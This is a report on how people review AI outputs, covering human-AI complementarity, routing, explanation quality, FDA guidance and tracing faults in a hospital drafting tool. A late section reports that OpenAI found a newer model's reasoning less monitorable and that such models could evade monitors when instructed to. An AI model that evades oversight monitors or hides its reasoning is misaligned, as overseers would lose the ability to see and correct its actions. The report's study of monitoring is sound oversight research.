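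The researchers define opportunity as the share of items on which the person is right and the model is wrong, and risk as the share on which the person is wrong and the model is right. The table shows both, comparing unaided people with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The other two cells follow from the published totals.

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) |
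| People wrong | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% |

Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of items and people alone on 62.5%. Someone who always picked the right answer when either side had it would be right on 78.0%, which is Sonnet's 65.3% plus the 12.7% that only people got right. In general, perfect selection beats the better of the two by the smaller of the opportunity and the risk. The 78.0% is a ceiling, because no real procedure can select perfectly without already knowing the answers.

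The ceiling falls when people and the model fail on the same items. If their errors had been independent, people would have been right on 62.5% of the items that Sonnet got wrong, and the opportunity would have been 21.7% of all items instead of 12.7%. The correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, measured on the same scale as the earlier correlation between two reviewers' misses. The correlation between the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash was 0.60. People therefore corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, although Gemini was more accurate overall. An organisation that picks its second reviewer by accuracy alone could pick one that corrects fewer of the model's errors.

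The robot tasks illustrate both quantities. In one group of instructions, people refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two unsafe tasks that people accepted. But people also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted.

These figures would be smaller in many real uses. Shi and colleagues chose datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, to leave room for correction. Opportunity cannot exceed the model's error rate, so at the invented hospital it is at most 4%.

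### How assistance removed useful corrections

In the alternative-answers condition, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers, each with a short reason. People saw the answers in random order, without the model's confidence. In the other condition, Gemini split the task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person. The table compares people's accuracy with and without each kind of help.

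| Help | All items | Items the model got right | Items the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative answers (Sonnet) | 62.5% → 61.7% | up 7.3 points | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Smaller questions (Gemini) | 62.5% → 64.5% | up 11.5 points | 36.2% → 21.8% |

Overall accuracy (the first column) changed little with help because accuracy rose on items the model got right and fell on items it got wrong. With Sonnet's alternatives, better answers on the 65.3% of items that Sonnet got right added about 4.8 points to overall accuracy, while worse answers on the other 34.7% took away about 5.6. People agreed with the model more often whether or not it was right. The opportunity fell from 12.7% to about 7% of items, which lowers the ceiling for perfect selection from 78% to about 72%.

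An average is even more misleading when errors are rare. Suppose the doctor at the invented hospital, working alone, stops 9 of the day's 12 faulty summaries and rejects 14 of the 288 sound ones. The doctor is then right on 283 of 300 summaries, or 94.3%. With an assistant, the doctor stops only 6 faulty summaries but rejects only 3 sound ones, and so is right on 291, or 97.0%. The hospital could report that the assistant had improved accuracy, even though the number of faulty summaries going out had doubled from three to six.

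Offering a correct alternative did little to prevent this. On the deception dataset, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, only 11% of the people who chose from the list picked the right one. In one item, a trading program had bought shares after receiving insider tips and told its manager about the tips. All three people without help gave the reference answer, that the message was not deceptive, but all three who saw Sonnet's candidates said it was deceptive, even though the correct answer was on the list.

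Splitting the task into smaller questions often left people little to do except approve the model's work. On a dataset about cultural knowledge, Gemini had already answered 96% of the smaller questions. These answers could also mislead people even when Gemini's final answer was right. One question asked for a Danish film director born a given number of years after two other people. Gemini named the correct director, but participants saw only its smaller questions and answers. Three participants started from different facts that Gemini had filled in, and each named a different wrong director.

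There are good reasons not to take the exact figures too seriously:

- The participants were crowd workers, and specialists might hold on to a correct judgement more firmly.
- Shi and colleagues collected the conditions in separate studies and could not establish that they had assigned people at random, so the differences may not be effects of the help.
- The assistants could not search the web, although the models they were compared with could do so on two factual datasets. This may partly explain why Sonnet's alternatives lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on one of them.
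- Each kind of help came from only one model, so nobody can separate the method from the model.

The results also varied widely by task, and both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on a small dataset about bias and fairness. But the loss of corrections appeared with both, and that loss matters most to anyone who relies on the reviewer as a safeguard.

An earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, May 2026), found a milder version of the same pattern. It included 1,886 items and over 420 recruited participants. On items where GPT-5-mini had low confidence, showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller rise could be chance.

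People in the study by Xu and colleagues did not get worse at correcting the model. One possible reason is that they received help only on items where the model was unsure. The October study included confident mistakes, and the model's written reasons for those may be more convincing. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so this explanation is a guess.

Xu and colleagues also found that splitting a task can produce smaller questions that miss its purpose. Splitting raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but did not improve deception detection. Given a conversation about gardening, the model produced smaller questions about gardening and none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. These figures are rough because the test had only 122 items across eight datasets.

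### Why routing has gained so little

Besides saving reviewers' time, routing can raise accuracy if people receive the items on which they do better than the model:

accuracy with routing = model's accuracy + corrections gained − correct answers lost

Each opportunity item sent to a person gains a correction, and each risk item sent to a person loses a correct answer. Three studies have measured the result on realistic tasks. The last row gives the October 2026 study's average over 260 set-ups, using the routing rule that did best on the test items in each, which favours routing.

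| | Fact-checking (2025) | Mixed tasks (May 2026) | Safety tasks (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 87.7% | 68.9% | 65.3% |
| People alone, by vote | 80.6% | 49.9% | 62.5% |
| Routing compared with the better of the two | +1.6 points | +0.4 points | −0.3 points |

Rishub Jain helped lead all three studies, so they are not fully independent. The 0.4-point gain in May is too small to distinguish from zero in a study of that size. In that study the opportunity was only 8.9%, and the model was 19 points more accurate than people, so sending an item to a person was usually a mistake.

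In the October study, people had many opportunities to correct the models, but confidence was a poor guide to where those were. When an item that Sonnet got right was compared with one it got wrong, its stated confidence was higher for the right one 73% of the time, against 50% by chance. The figure was 68% for Gemini and 64% for agreement among the three people. Even knowing that the model is likely to be wrong isn't enough, because the person may be wrong on the same item. On the robot and deception tasks, several routing methods all missed the same 59% or so of the corrections that people could have made.

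Fact-checking went better because the model's confidence was more informative. Jain and colleagues had people and a Google DeepMind model judge 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. On the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

The researchers then gave people the model's search results and quotations from its sources, but not its verdict. Accuracy on the 280 sentences rose to 84.5%, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. This is one of the few clear demonstrations of complementarity on a realistic task where the model is better than people overall. But these figures imply that about three-quarters of the remaining errors were in sentences that no person saw because the model was confident about them, so better reviewers could not fix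 those errors.

### How unusual complementarity is

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. MIT Sloan reports that combinations were more promising when people alone were better than the AI, and when the task was to create something rather than make a decision.

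Most of these experiments used older systems, since the search for studies ended in June 2023. They still matter for review, which is a decision task. If a newer model is better than its reviewers, review becomes more like the cases in which combinations of humans and AI did badly. The average result does not rule out a good design, as the fact-checking result shows, but an assurance case cannot assume complementarity without measuring it.

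### Design choices the evidence favours

The best-supported approach is to show reviewers evidence but withhold the model's verdict. In the fact-checking study, showing people sources and quotations raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the model judged correctly, and did not detectably lower it on sentences the model misjudged. When people also saw the model's reasoning and verdict, they followed its mistakes. At the invented hospital, a model could list the record's entries on allergies, drug changes and test results, with page numbers, and let the doctor decide what the summary should contain.

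A related option is to record the reviewer's own judgement before showing the model's. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which deciding first reduced over-reliance, and Shi and colleagues suggest testing this for oversight. Neither study tried it, so the support is indirect. It is also difficult to do in ordinary output review, where the reviewer starts from the model's draft. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people checking an AI that is usually right, and describes how hard it is to help someone who has already seen the AI's answer.

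It also takes time. Suppose the hospital's doctor spends three extra minutes per patient noting the main drugs, allergies and follow-up from the record before opening the draft. In 300 minutes the doctor could then check 20 drafts instead of 25. If the doctor already catches 80% of errors and the drafts are equally risky, catching every error in those 20 would only match the number caught before. Doing this for only five drafts a day would reduce the total from 25 to 23, and the hospital would still learn which errors the doctor finds before seeing the draft and which the doctor no longer flags after seeing it.

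When several people judge the same item, counting their separate votes seems better than having them reach agreement. Carro and colleagues found that discussion did not improve human judges' performance, and that making a panel of identical models agree lowered the panel's accuracy. If a model splits up the task, someone should check that one of the parts still covers the question the review is meant to answer.

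AI assistance that helps reviewers at first may stop helping as they gain practice. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of fact-checkers, who by then had more practice, their unassisted accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing them the sources and quotations no longer made a detectable difference, and showing them the model's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than working alone. A hospital that tested an assistant on new reviewers would have to test it again once they had learned the job.

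## Choosing explanations that help reviewers find errors

Many AI tools explain their outputs. A fraud detector might highlight the details of a payment that raised its score, and a language model can write out reasons for its answer. An explanation is useful if it helps the reviewer catch more errors, or the same errors faster. Reviewers may like an explanation that does neither, and it can do harm if it leads them to stop looking.

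### What a quicker check costs

To weigh errors against reviewers' time, the invented hospital can measure both in minutes. Suppose a missed error does as much harm as losing 500 minutes of work. Then

net gain per draft = (error rate × catch rate × 500) − minutes spent checking.

A careful 12-minute check that catches 80% of errors is worth 4% × 80% × 500, or 16 minutes, for a net gain of 4 minutes. Suppose the tool adds a plausible explanation to each draft. The doctor reads it, checks less of the patient's record and finishes in 5 minutes, but catches only 30% of errors. The table also includes the one-minute skim from the earlier example.

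| Check | Minutes per draft | Catch rate | Value of errors caught (minutes) | Net gain (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, no explanation | 12 | 80% | 16 | 4 |
| With the explanation | 5 | 30% | 6 | 1 |
| Skim, no explanation | 1 | 20% | 4 | 3 |

The check with the explanation misses 70% of errors, compared with 20% for the careful check, and its net gain is lower than even a skim's. It would have to catch 45% of errors to match the careful check's net gain. The doctor may well prefer it anyway, because it is quicker and provides a reason for each approval.

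Changing the figure for the harm would not make this explanation worthwhile. The careful check is worth doing if a missed error does harm equivalent to more than 375 minutes. The explained check is worth doing only above about 417 minutes, where the careful check always gains more. The explanation does not help when time is short, either. In 300 minutes, the doctor can do 25 careful checks, which catch 0.8 errors on average if all drafts are equally risky, or 60 explained checks, which catch 0.72.

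### What each kind of explanation shows

A faithful explanation shows what determined the model's output. Researchers also call this property correctness or fidelity. An output can still be wrong when its explanation is faithful. If the model copied a dose from an out-of-date drug list, a faithful explanation would show that the dose came from that list, but the doctor reviewing it would still have to notice that the list was old.

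| Kind of explanation | What it shows | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Which parts of the input influenced the output most, often as a heat map | Whether those parts justify the output |
| Similar cases | Earlier cases that resemble this one | Whether this case differs in some way that matters |
| Counterfactual | A change to the input that would have changed the output | Whether the original output was right |
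| Links to source passages | Where a statement supposedly comes from | What the output leaves out |
| Stated confidence | How likely the model rates its answer to be right | Where the error is, or that a confident answer is wrong |
| Written reasoning | An argument for the output, step by step | Whether those steps produced the output |

Feature attribution suits systems that turn a fixed set of inputs into one number or label, because software can vary each input and measure how the output changes. For a patient with a 17% predicted chance of returning to hospital within a month, it might show that three earlier admissions raised the figure. An AI-written discharge summary is harder to explain this way because it contains hundreds of words, each with its own influences. If the summary leaves out an allergy, a heat map of what influenced each word won't reveal the omission.

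Links to source passages help reviewers find wrong statements. Suppose eight of the hospital's 12 daily errors are wrong statements and four are omissions. A doctor who follows every link might take 5 minutes per draft and catch 90% of the wrong statements but none of the omissions. The overall catch rate would then be 60%, which is worth 12 minutes per draft. Subtracting the 5 minutes of review leaves a net gain of 7 minutes, compared with 4 for the careful check.

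The links are therefore worth using, but they may not be enough for the hospital's assurance case. If doctors checked all 300 drafts this way, 4.8 faulty summaries would still go out each day, twice as many as with careful checks. To reduce that number, somebody would have to check the record for anything the summaries left out. Doctors must also open the linked passages, because a link may lead to a page that does not support the statement or that a later entry has replaced.

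### Do explanations have to allow verification?

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's prediction, and that explanations often disappoint because they don't allow this. If an AI recommends a dose, a link to the prescription chart lets the doctor check it. A heat map over the patient's record shows what influenced the model, but the doctor still has to work out the right dose. Fok and Weld add that for most tasks, no kind of explanation makes verification easy.

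The overall evidence on explanations fits this theory. Bansal, Wu and colleagues observed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) that explanations in earlier studies had improved the performance of people working with AI only when the AI alone outperformed both the people and the best team. Those people would have done even better by accepting every output, so their improvement is poor evidence that explanations helped them catch errors. Guo, Ustun and Hullman point out in *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) that about half of the results in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues involved explanations, and that the explanations did not significantly improve decisions.

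Guo and colleagues nevertheless reject the theory, and one experiment they re-analysed counts against it. Participants decided, with an AI's help, whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Some saw a heat map of the words that influenced the AI, some saw similar reviews, and others saw a heat map that highlighted words at random.

| Explanation | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
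|---|---|---|
| Heat map of influential words | 10 | 7 to 13 |
| Similar reviews | 8 | 4 to 11 |
| Random heat map | 7 | 3 to 10 |

Accuracy rose even with random highlighting, which cannot help anyone verify a verdict. Guo and colleagues conclude that verifiability matters only to the extent that the explanation itself reveals the right answer. An explanation can also help indirectly, by leading people to better use the evidence they already have.

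Fok and Weld's "only" therefore seems too strong. But the result is weak evidence for genuine heat maps, which beat random ones by just three points, with overlapping confidence intervals. Most of the gain could have come from something other than the maps' content. Perhaps any highlighting made people reread the review. A hospital testing an explanation should give some reviewers a sham version, much as a drug trial uses a placebo.

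Verifiability is still a good guide to choosing explanations. The doctor is looking for particular errors in a document and can confirm most of them by comparing a statement with a page of the record. The fact-checking study described earlier also supports showing reviewers sources rather than the model's verdict.

### How much an explanation could add

Guo and colleagues also provide a way to estimate, before building an explanation, whether it has anything to add. They score each decision by its consequences and imagine a perfect reasoner who knows how often each pattern of evidence goes with each outcome. Software computes an explanation from the model's input and output, so a perfect reasoner who already has both gains nothing from it:

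best score with input, output and explanation = best score with input and output.

Explanations can help real people only because people do not extract everything from the evidence. A doctor might overlook a kidney result on page 90 that a perfect reasoner would use. Guo and colleagues measure the room for improvement in three steps, here with the hospital's figures and ignoring false alarms:

- **The most that the evidence could add.** If the hospital approved every draft unread, missed errors would cost 4% × 500, or 20 minutes per draft. A perfect reader of the record would lose nothing, so the evidence is worth up to 20 minutes.
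- **What reviewers leave unused.** A doctor who catches 80% of errors still loses 4 minutes per draft. No explanation can improve that doctor's decisions by more than 4 minutes' worth, though it could also save time. A doctor who skims and catches 20% loses 16 minutes, so an explanation could add much more.
- **What the explanation adds in practice.** The hospital can find this only by comparing doctors who have the explanation with doctors who do not.

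In the hotel-review task, people's decisions captured only about a fifth of what the evidence could have added, which left plenty of room for help. Guo and colleagues contrast this with the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative. The explanations in that experiment contained almost no useful information beyond what people's decisions already reflected, and their measured effects ranged from a loss of two percentage points to a gain of one. Guo and colleagues argue that their method would have predicted this failure, but they applied it after the results were known.

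They also applied the method to chest X-rays and the decision to order a biopsy. Similar cases and counterfactual cases carried more information than two popular attribution methods, LIME and SHAP. All four carried far less than the patient's images and records, and they added little to a simulated doctor's decisions. No real doctors took part, so the example illustrates the method but does not show how clinicians use explanations.

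Before choosing an explanation, the hospital should test which errors doctors miss without one. If they miss drug interactions but rarely overlook allergies, links to the allergy sheet would save them some time but help them catch few extra errors.

### How correct an explanation has to be

Developers usually test explanations by using software to measure how well they match what drives the model. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether closer matches help people understand the model better. They recruited 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree and asked them to predict how an AI would classify line graphs.

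Baer and colleagues generated each graph as a random wandering line and added a peak for Class A or a valley for Class B. Other peaks and valleys in the line looked similar, so participants needed the heat map to know which one mattered. The AI was simulated and always followed the rule, so the researchers knew exactly what a correct explanation would highlight.

They then shifted the highlighted area to make some explanations less correct. In the 70% condition, for example, 70% of the highlighted area covered the peak or valley that mattered, and the rest covered an irrelevant stretch next to it. Each participant saw explanations at only one level of correctness. They practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the class of 20 more without it. Guessing would be right half the time.

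| Correctness of explanations | Participants | Correct predictions | Participants who described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

At 70% correctness, participants did little better than guessing, and making the explanations worse had no meaningful further effect. It is unclear whether 85% is good enough, because the estimated loss was 6.6 percentage points but the data are consistent with anything from a loss of 14.8 to a gain of 1.7.

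Fully correct explanations didn't work for everyone either. Of the 51 people who saw them, 23 predicted at least 80% of the test graphs correctly, while many others stayed close to chance. The heat map showed where to look, but people still had to work out that peaks and valleys decided the class. Of the 23 who predicted well, only 12 could describe the rule.

People's reports of their own understanding were a poor guide to their performance. In the group with fully correct explanations, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40% in the group with 70% correct explanations and 37% in the group with 55% correct ones. These ratings were somewhat related to performance when the explanations were fully correct, but mostly had very little relation to it otherwise. If the hospital's doctors say that an explanation helps them, that is weak evidence that they catch more errors.

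The experiment did not measure whether people catch errors, because the simulated AI made none. Every group had some explanation, so we cannot tell from the results whether a bad explanation is worse than none. Baer and colleagues cite other work that suggests it can be. Morrison and colleagues found that misleading explanations made people, especially non-experts, worse at identifying birds. Spitzer and colleagues found that people who had worked with incorrect explanations of architectural styles later did worse on their own, and junior doctors could face a similar risk.

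Nobody can place a real explanation precisely on this scale, because the true reasons for a model's output are usually unknown and different measures of correctness can give conflicting results for the same explanation. So although a vendor's faithfulness score is useful, it does not show that reviewers will find more errors.

### How practitioners test explanations

Few people who use explanations seem to test them on the people who will rely on them. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of explanation methods. Only four (11.8%) had run user studies. Fifteen (44.1%) had compared explanations with expert knowledge, while eight (23.5%) had not tested faithfulness or had assumed it. When asked about difficulties, 15 said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and 15 had trouble explaining the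 results to end users.

Convenience also influenced which methods respondents chose. Just over half cited ease of implementation or good documentation, and 29.4% cited rigorous research. Still, 44.1% said explanations had helped significantly, and another 32.4% said they had helped moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer. Many respondents were also using explanations to debug models or find patterns in data, which is different from reviewing single outputs.

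Research papers have a similar gap. Moshkovitz and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify 617 papers on explaining models, all from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 77% proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% included a user study. These percentages are approximate, since Gemini's answers matched the researchers' on 22 of the 25 they checked by hand. The sample excluded human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common.

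A better test uses the real reviewers and cases with known answers. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes one that researchers designed with Feedzai, a financial start-up. Professional fraud analysts reviewed past online purchases that the researchers already knew to be fraudulent or legitimate. The researchers compared how well the analysts performed with different explanations and with none.

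The hospital could do the same with old drafts that clinicians have already marked, recording review time as well as errors caught. Suppose doctors with source links catch 24 of 40 known errors and take 5 minutes per draft, while doctors without them catch 32 and take 12 minutes. The net-gain formula uses these catch rates and times. The hospital should report omissions and wrong statements separately, because a single catch rate could hide that doctors with the links found no omissions.

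### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The hospital's model might write that it halved a patient's dose because of poor kidney function. Relins and Birks argue that general-purpose AI produces fluent rationalizations that only look like explanations. For narrow systems, attribution methods provide at least partial transparency.

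The doctor can use the model's reasoning as a list of claims to check, even if the model arrived at the dose in some other way. The kidney result is in the record, and a pharmacist can say whether it justifies half the dose. But the explanation's fluency is no evidence that it describes how the model chose the dose. The model may have copied it from an old prescription and then produced a medical reason that sounded right.

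Faithfulness matters when someone uses the reasoning to judge how the model works. A system reviewer might read 200 chains of thought, find no mention of out-of-date drug lists, and conclude that the model ignores them. To test that conclusion, the hospital could run 100 test records with and without an old drug list. If the list changed the dose in 40 drafts but appeared in the reasoning for only 10 of those, its influence would have been visible in the reasoning a quarter of the time.

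AI companies also read chains of thought to detect when a model is doing something it shouldn't. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues helped write a 2025 paper that called this a valuable but "fragile" way to watch AI agents. According to OpenAI, monitoring has helped its researchers reduce misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour the developers didn't intend.

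In September 2026 OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Monitorability is how well someone can tell what a model is doing by reading its reasoning. At most output lengths, Astra's was significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. This finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. The company saw no evidence that Astra hid its reasoning in ordinary, seemingly unrelated text, and it therefore thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. In its evaluations, Astra was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

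The findings show that a company can release a new model whose reasoning reveals less than its predecessor's. A hospital that relied on written reasoning in system review would therefore have to repeat its faithfulness test after every update, even if the new model made fewer errors. The findings do not show that Astra routinely hides what it is doing. And because they concern misconduct, not medical mistakes, they do not establish whether Astra's reasoning would help a doctor find a wrong dose.

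Future models may write down less of their reasoning. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' alarm that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly, so a model can do more of its work without putting it into words. Their main fear, perhaps more than Astra itself, was that other companies would adopt the technique and take it further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

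### What the FDA expects clinicians to be able to review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers whether clinicians can review the basis of a software recommendation when it decides whether the software is legally a medical device. Its final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued in January 2026, explains which software for health professionals falls outside the legal definition of a medical device. The guidance is not binding, but it interprets a law that sets four criteria, and software must meet all of them to fall outside the definition.

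The fourth criterion is that the software must be intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they rely mainly on their own judgement. To meet it, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling should:

- state its purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for;
- identify the medical information it needs and the quality that information must have;
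- describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm, with the data they used and the results of clinical studies;
- give relevant facts about the individual patient, and flag missing, corrupted or unexpected data.

The last item is the most useful for finding errors in a single output. If the hospital's tool warned that a patient's record contained no kidney result from the past month, the doctor would know to check the doses that depend on kidney function. The validation results are more useful to the hospital's system reviewers, because a doctor can't use an average error rate to identify which draft is wrong. The FDA also warns against information overload and recommends putting the most relevant information first. It adds that some developers may need usability tests to find out whether clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation.

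Software for urgent decisions fails the criterion because clinicians are unlikely to have time for an independent review. The FDA reasons that automation bias increases when there is too little time to consider other information. For example, software that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack or similar event might escape oversight as a device, but software that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours would not. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency moved this restriction from the third criterion to the fourth without clarifying which decisions count as time-critical.

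The guidance gives discharge papers as an example of software output that meets the third criterion, which covers support for clinicians' decisions. If the invented hospital were in the United States, its drafting tool might therefore fall outside the definition of a device, provided it met the other three criteria. The FDA's reasoning about time applies to the hospital's workload too. Although a discharge summary is rarely as urgent as a heart attack, a doctor who has one minute per draft has no more time for an independent review than a doctor in an emergency. Meeting the fourth criterion would show that the vendor had designed the tool for independent review, but not that the hospital's doctors were able to carry one out.

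The FDA may change its rules for medical devices that use generative AI. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes a discussion paper that the FDA published on 18 August 2026, with comments due by 19 October. In it, the agency acknowledges that some users might not be able to identify incorrect outputs and could be harmed by relying on them. The paper imposes no new requirements, but the agency intends to follow it with formal guidance, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The FDA has also given a "breakthrough" designation to two AI tools that draft preliminary radiology reports. The designation is meant to speed up development and review but does not approve the tools for sale. Radiologists are expected to review the drafts from both tools.

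## Giving reviewers the means to trace faults

An explanation may help a doctor find the error in one draft, but it does not stop the tool from making the same error again. If the doctor can only accept or reject drafts, the hospital's log records that a draft was bad and little else. Suppose a discharge summary at the invented hospital leaves out a patient's blood thinner, an omission that raises the patient's risk of a stroke. The doctor rejects the draft and asks for another, which includes the drug. The doctor would reasonably assume the omission was a one-off. Nobody would learn whether the fault lay in the model, the software around it or the patient's record, or how many other patients it affected.

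To find that out, the hospital has to debug the tool. Someone reproduces the error, reduces the input to what triggers it, locates the step that caused it, finds which other cases the same fault affects, fixes the fault and retests the tool.

### Tracing the missing blood thinner

The figures in this example are invented. An engineer first gives the same record to the same version of the model 20 times. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the drafts differ, and 7 of the 20 omit the blood thinner. The true rate could plausibly be from 18% to 57%, but the omission clearly recurs. If the rate is 35%, an engineer who generated only one new draft would miss the fault 65% of the time, and one who generated three would miss it 27% of the time.

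The patient's record has 64 pages. The engineer deletes half of them and runs the model on the rest 20 times. If the omissions continue, the deleted pages were not necessary to cause them. If they stop, the engineer restores those pages and deletes others. After several rounds only four pages remain: the drug charts from two wards and the note that moved the patient from one to the other. The omissions continue with these four pages but stop when the engineer removes the second ward's chart. Some faults occur only in long records and disappear as the input shrinks, which is also a useful clue.

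The engineer then reads the trace, which records the steps, tool calls and intermediate results behind an output. The hospital's tool selects pages, lists the patient's current drugs and writes the summary from that list. In all seven faulty runs, the selected pages mentioned the blood thinner but the list did not. When the engineer inserts the correct list and repeats only the writing step 20 times, every draft mentions the drug. The fault is therefore in the listing step, which sometimes treats a drug as stopped because the newest chart does not repeat it. An automatic check that compared the summary with only the newest chart would have missed the omission too.

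This suggests that other patients who changed wards are at risk. The hospital examines 400 past summaries of patients on blood thinners, half of whom had moved between wards. The drug is missing from 18 of the 200 summaries for patients who moved and from 2 of the 200 for the others. If moving made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about three times in 10,000. The tool drafted each summary only once, so the 18 omissions understate the number of affected records. If the tool omitted the drug in 35% of runs on every affected record, 18 omissions would imply about 51 affected records.

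To repair the fault, the engineer merges the charts before the model lists the drugs, and marks a drug as stopped only if a doctor stopped it. The retest starts with new drafts from the original record. If 20 drafts all mention the blood thinner, the true omission rate could still be as high as 14%, and it takes about 60 clean drafts to bring that limit below 5%. The hospital also needs to test the repair on records from new patients who moved between wards, because the engineer designed it around the old ones. It should also test records from patients who did not move and look for new kinds of error. For example, a merged chart might bring back a blood thinner that a surgeon had stopped, and the patient could bleed. Until the repair passes, ward doctors can write the summaries for patients who have moved.

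### What access each step needs

| Step | What it needs | Can the hospital get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the error | The exact input, and the same model version and settings | Only if the vendor keeps old versions available |
| Reduce the input | Permission to run edited records somewhere secure | Usually |
| Locate the step | A trace with intermediate results | Only if the tool records one and the vendor shares it |
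| Find similar cases | Past summaries that clinicians have marked, with facts such as ward moves | Yes |
| Repair | Control of the software, the instructions or the model | Partly |
| Retest | New test cases and a fixed version of the repaired tool | Yes, with the vendor's help |

The hospital should settle most of this before it buys the tool. If the vendor replaces the model after an error, nobody can reliably reproduce it, and a clean rerun might only mean that the new version fails on different records. Saved inputs contain patient data, so the hospital also has to decide who may see them and for how long.

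Some records may not be trustworthy. *Auditable Agents* (2026) argues that an AI agent whose tools accept unchecked input cannot produce reliable records of its actions. In a security analysis of public agent code, 64% of the findings concerned tool functions that accept unchecked input from a language model. This figure is a share of the findings, not of the agents, and it is indirect evidence about record-keeping. It is still a good reason for the hospital to test whether a trace matches what the tool did.

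The engineer repaired the blood thinner fault without looking inside the model. Explaining why the model misreads the charts might require access to its parameters and the signals that pass through it as it works. Customers of a closed model do not have this access, so the hospital would have to ask the vendor to investigate, or use a model whose developer publishes the parameters.

### Tools for finding faults

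| Tool | What it needs | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the input and rerunning | Repeated use of the model | Most customers |
| Search for failing subgroups | Marked outputs and facts about each case | Any customer with enough marked cases |
| Trace viewer with replay | Traces, and a way to restart from a saved step | Whoever runs the agent |
| Tracing behaviour to training data | The training data, and for some methods the model's parameters | The developer, or auditors it admits |
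| Inspection of internal representations | The model's internal signals | The developer, admitted auditors, or anyone who runs an open model |

Software can already do much of the editing and rerunning. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) describes a system that looks for odd behaviour in a model and tests possible causes by changing the prompt. In one case, Google's Gemma model answered in 26 of 30 runs that a short function returned whole numbers from 2 to 9, when the real range was 2 to 11. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min". When the system renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred in only one of 30 runs, so the misleading names had apparently caused it. A full investigation costs roughly $1 to $2. The system also writes an explanation of each behaviour, but many of these explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong, so Karvonen and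 colleagues treat only the measured effects of the edits as ground truth.

A subgroup search looks for kinds of cases on which a model does unusually badly. *BehaviorBox* (2025) points out that an overall score can hide large differences between groups, and that it is hard to know in advance which groups matter. A person may also have to say which errors belong together, although software can reduce that work. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) got competitive accuracy for several groups using only 2–10% of the available labels on group membership. They were looking for comments that a toxicity classifier misjudged, which is a much simpler task than judging summaries.

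The hospital had a reason to suspect ward moves before it counted any cases. If it had instead compared 40 groupings, such as weekday, age and diagnosis, about two would have passed the usual 5% test by chance. So *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) describes groups found by an automatic search as candidates, not confirmed findings, even though one had an error rate of 95%. The hospital should test any group found this way on new cases before it repairs anything.

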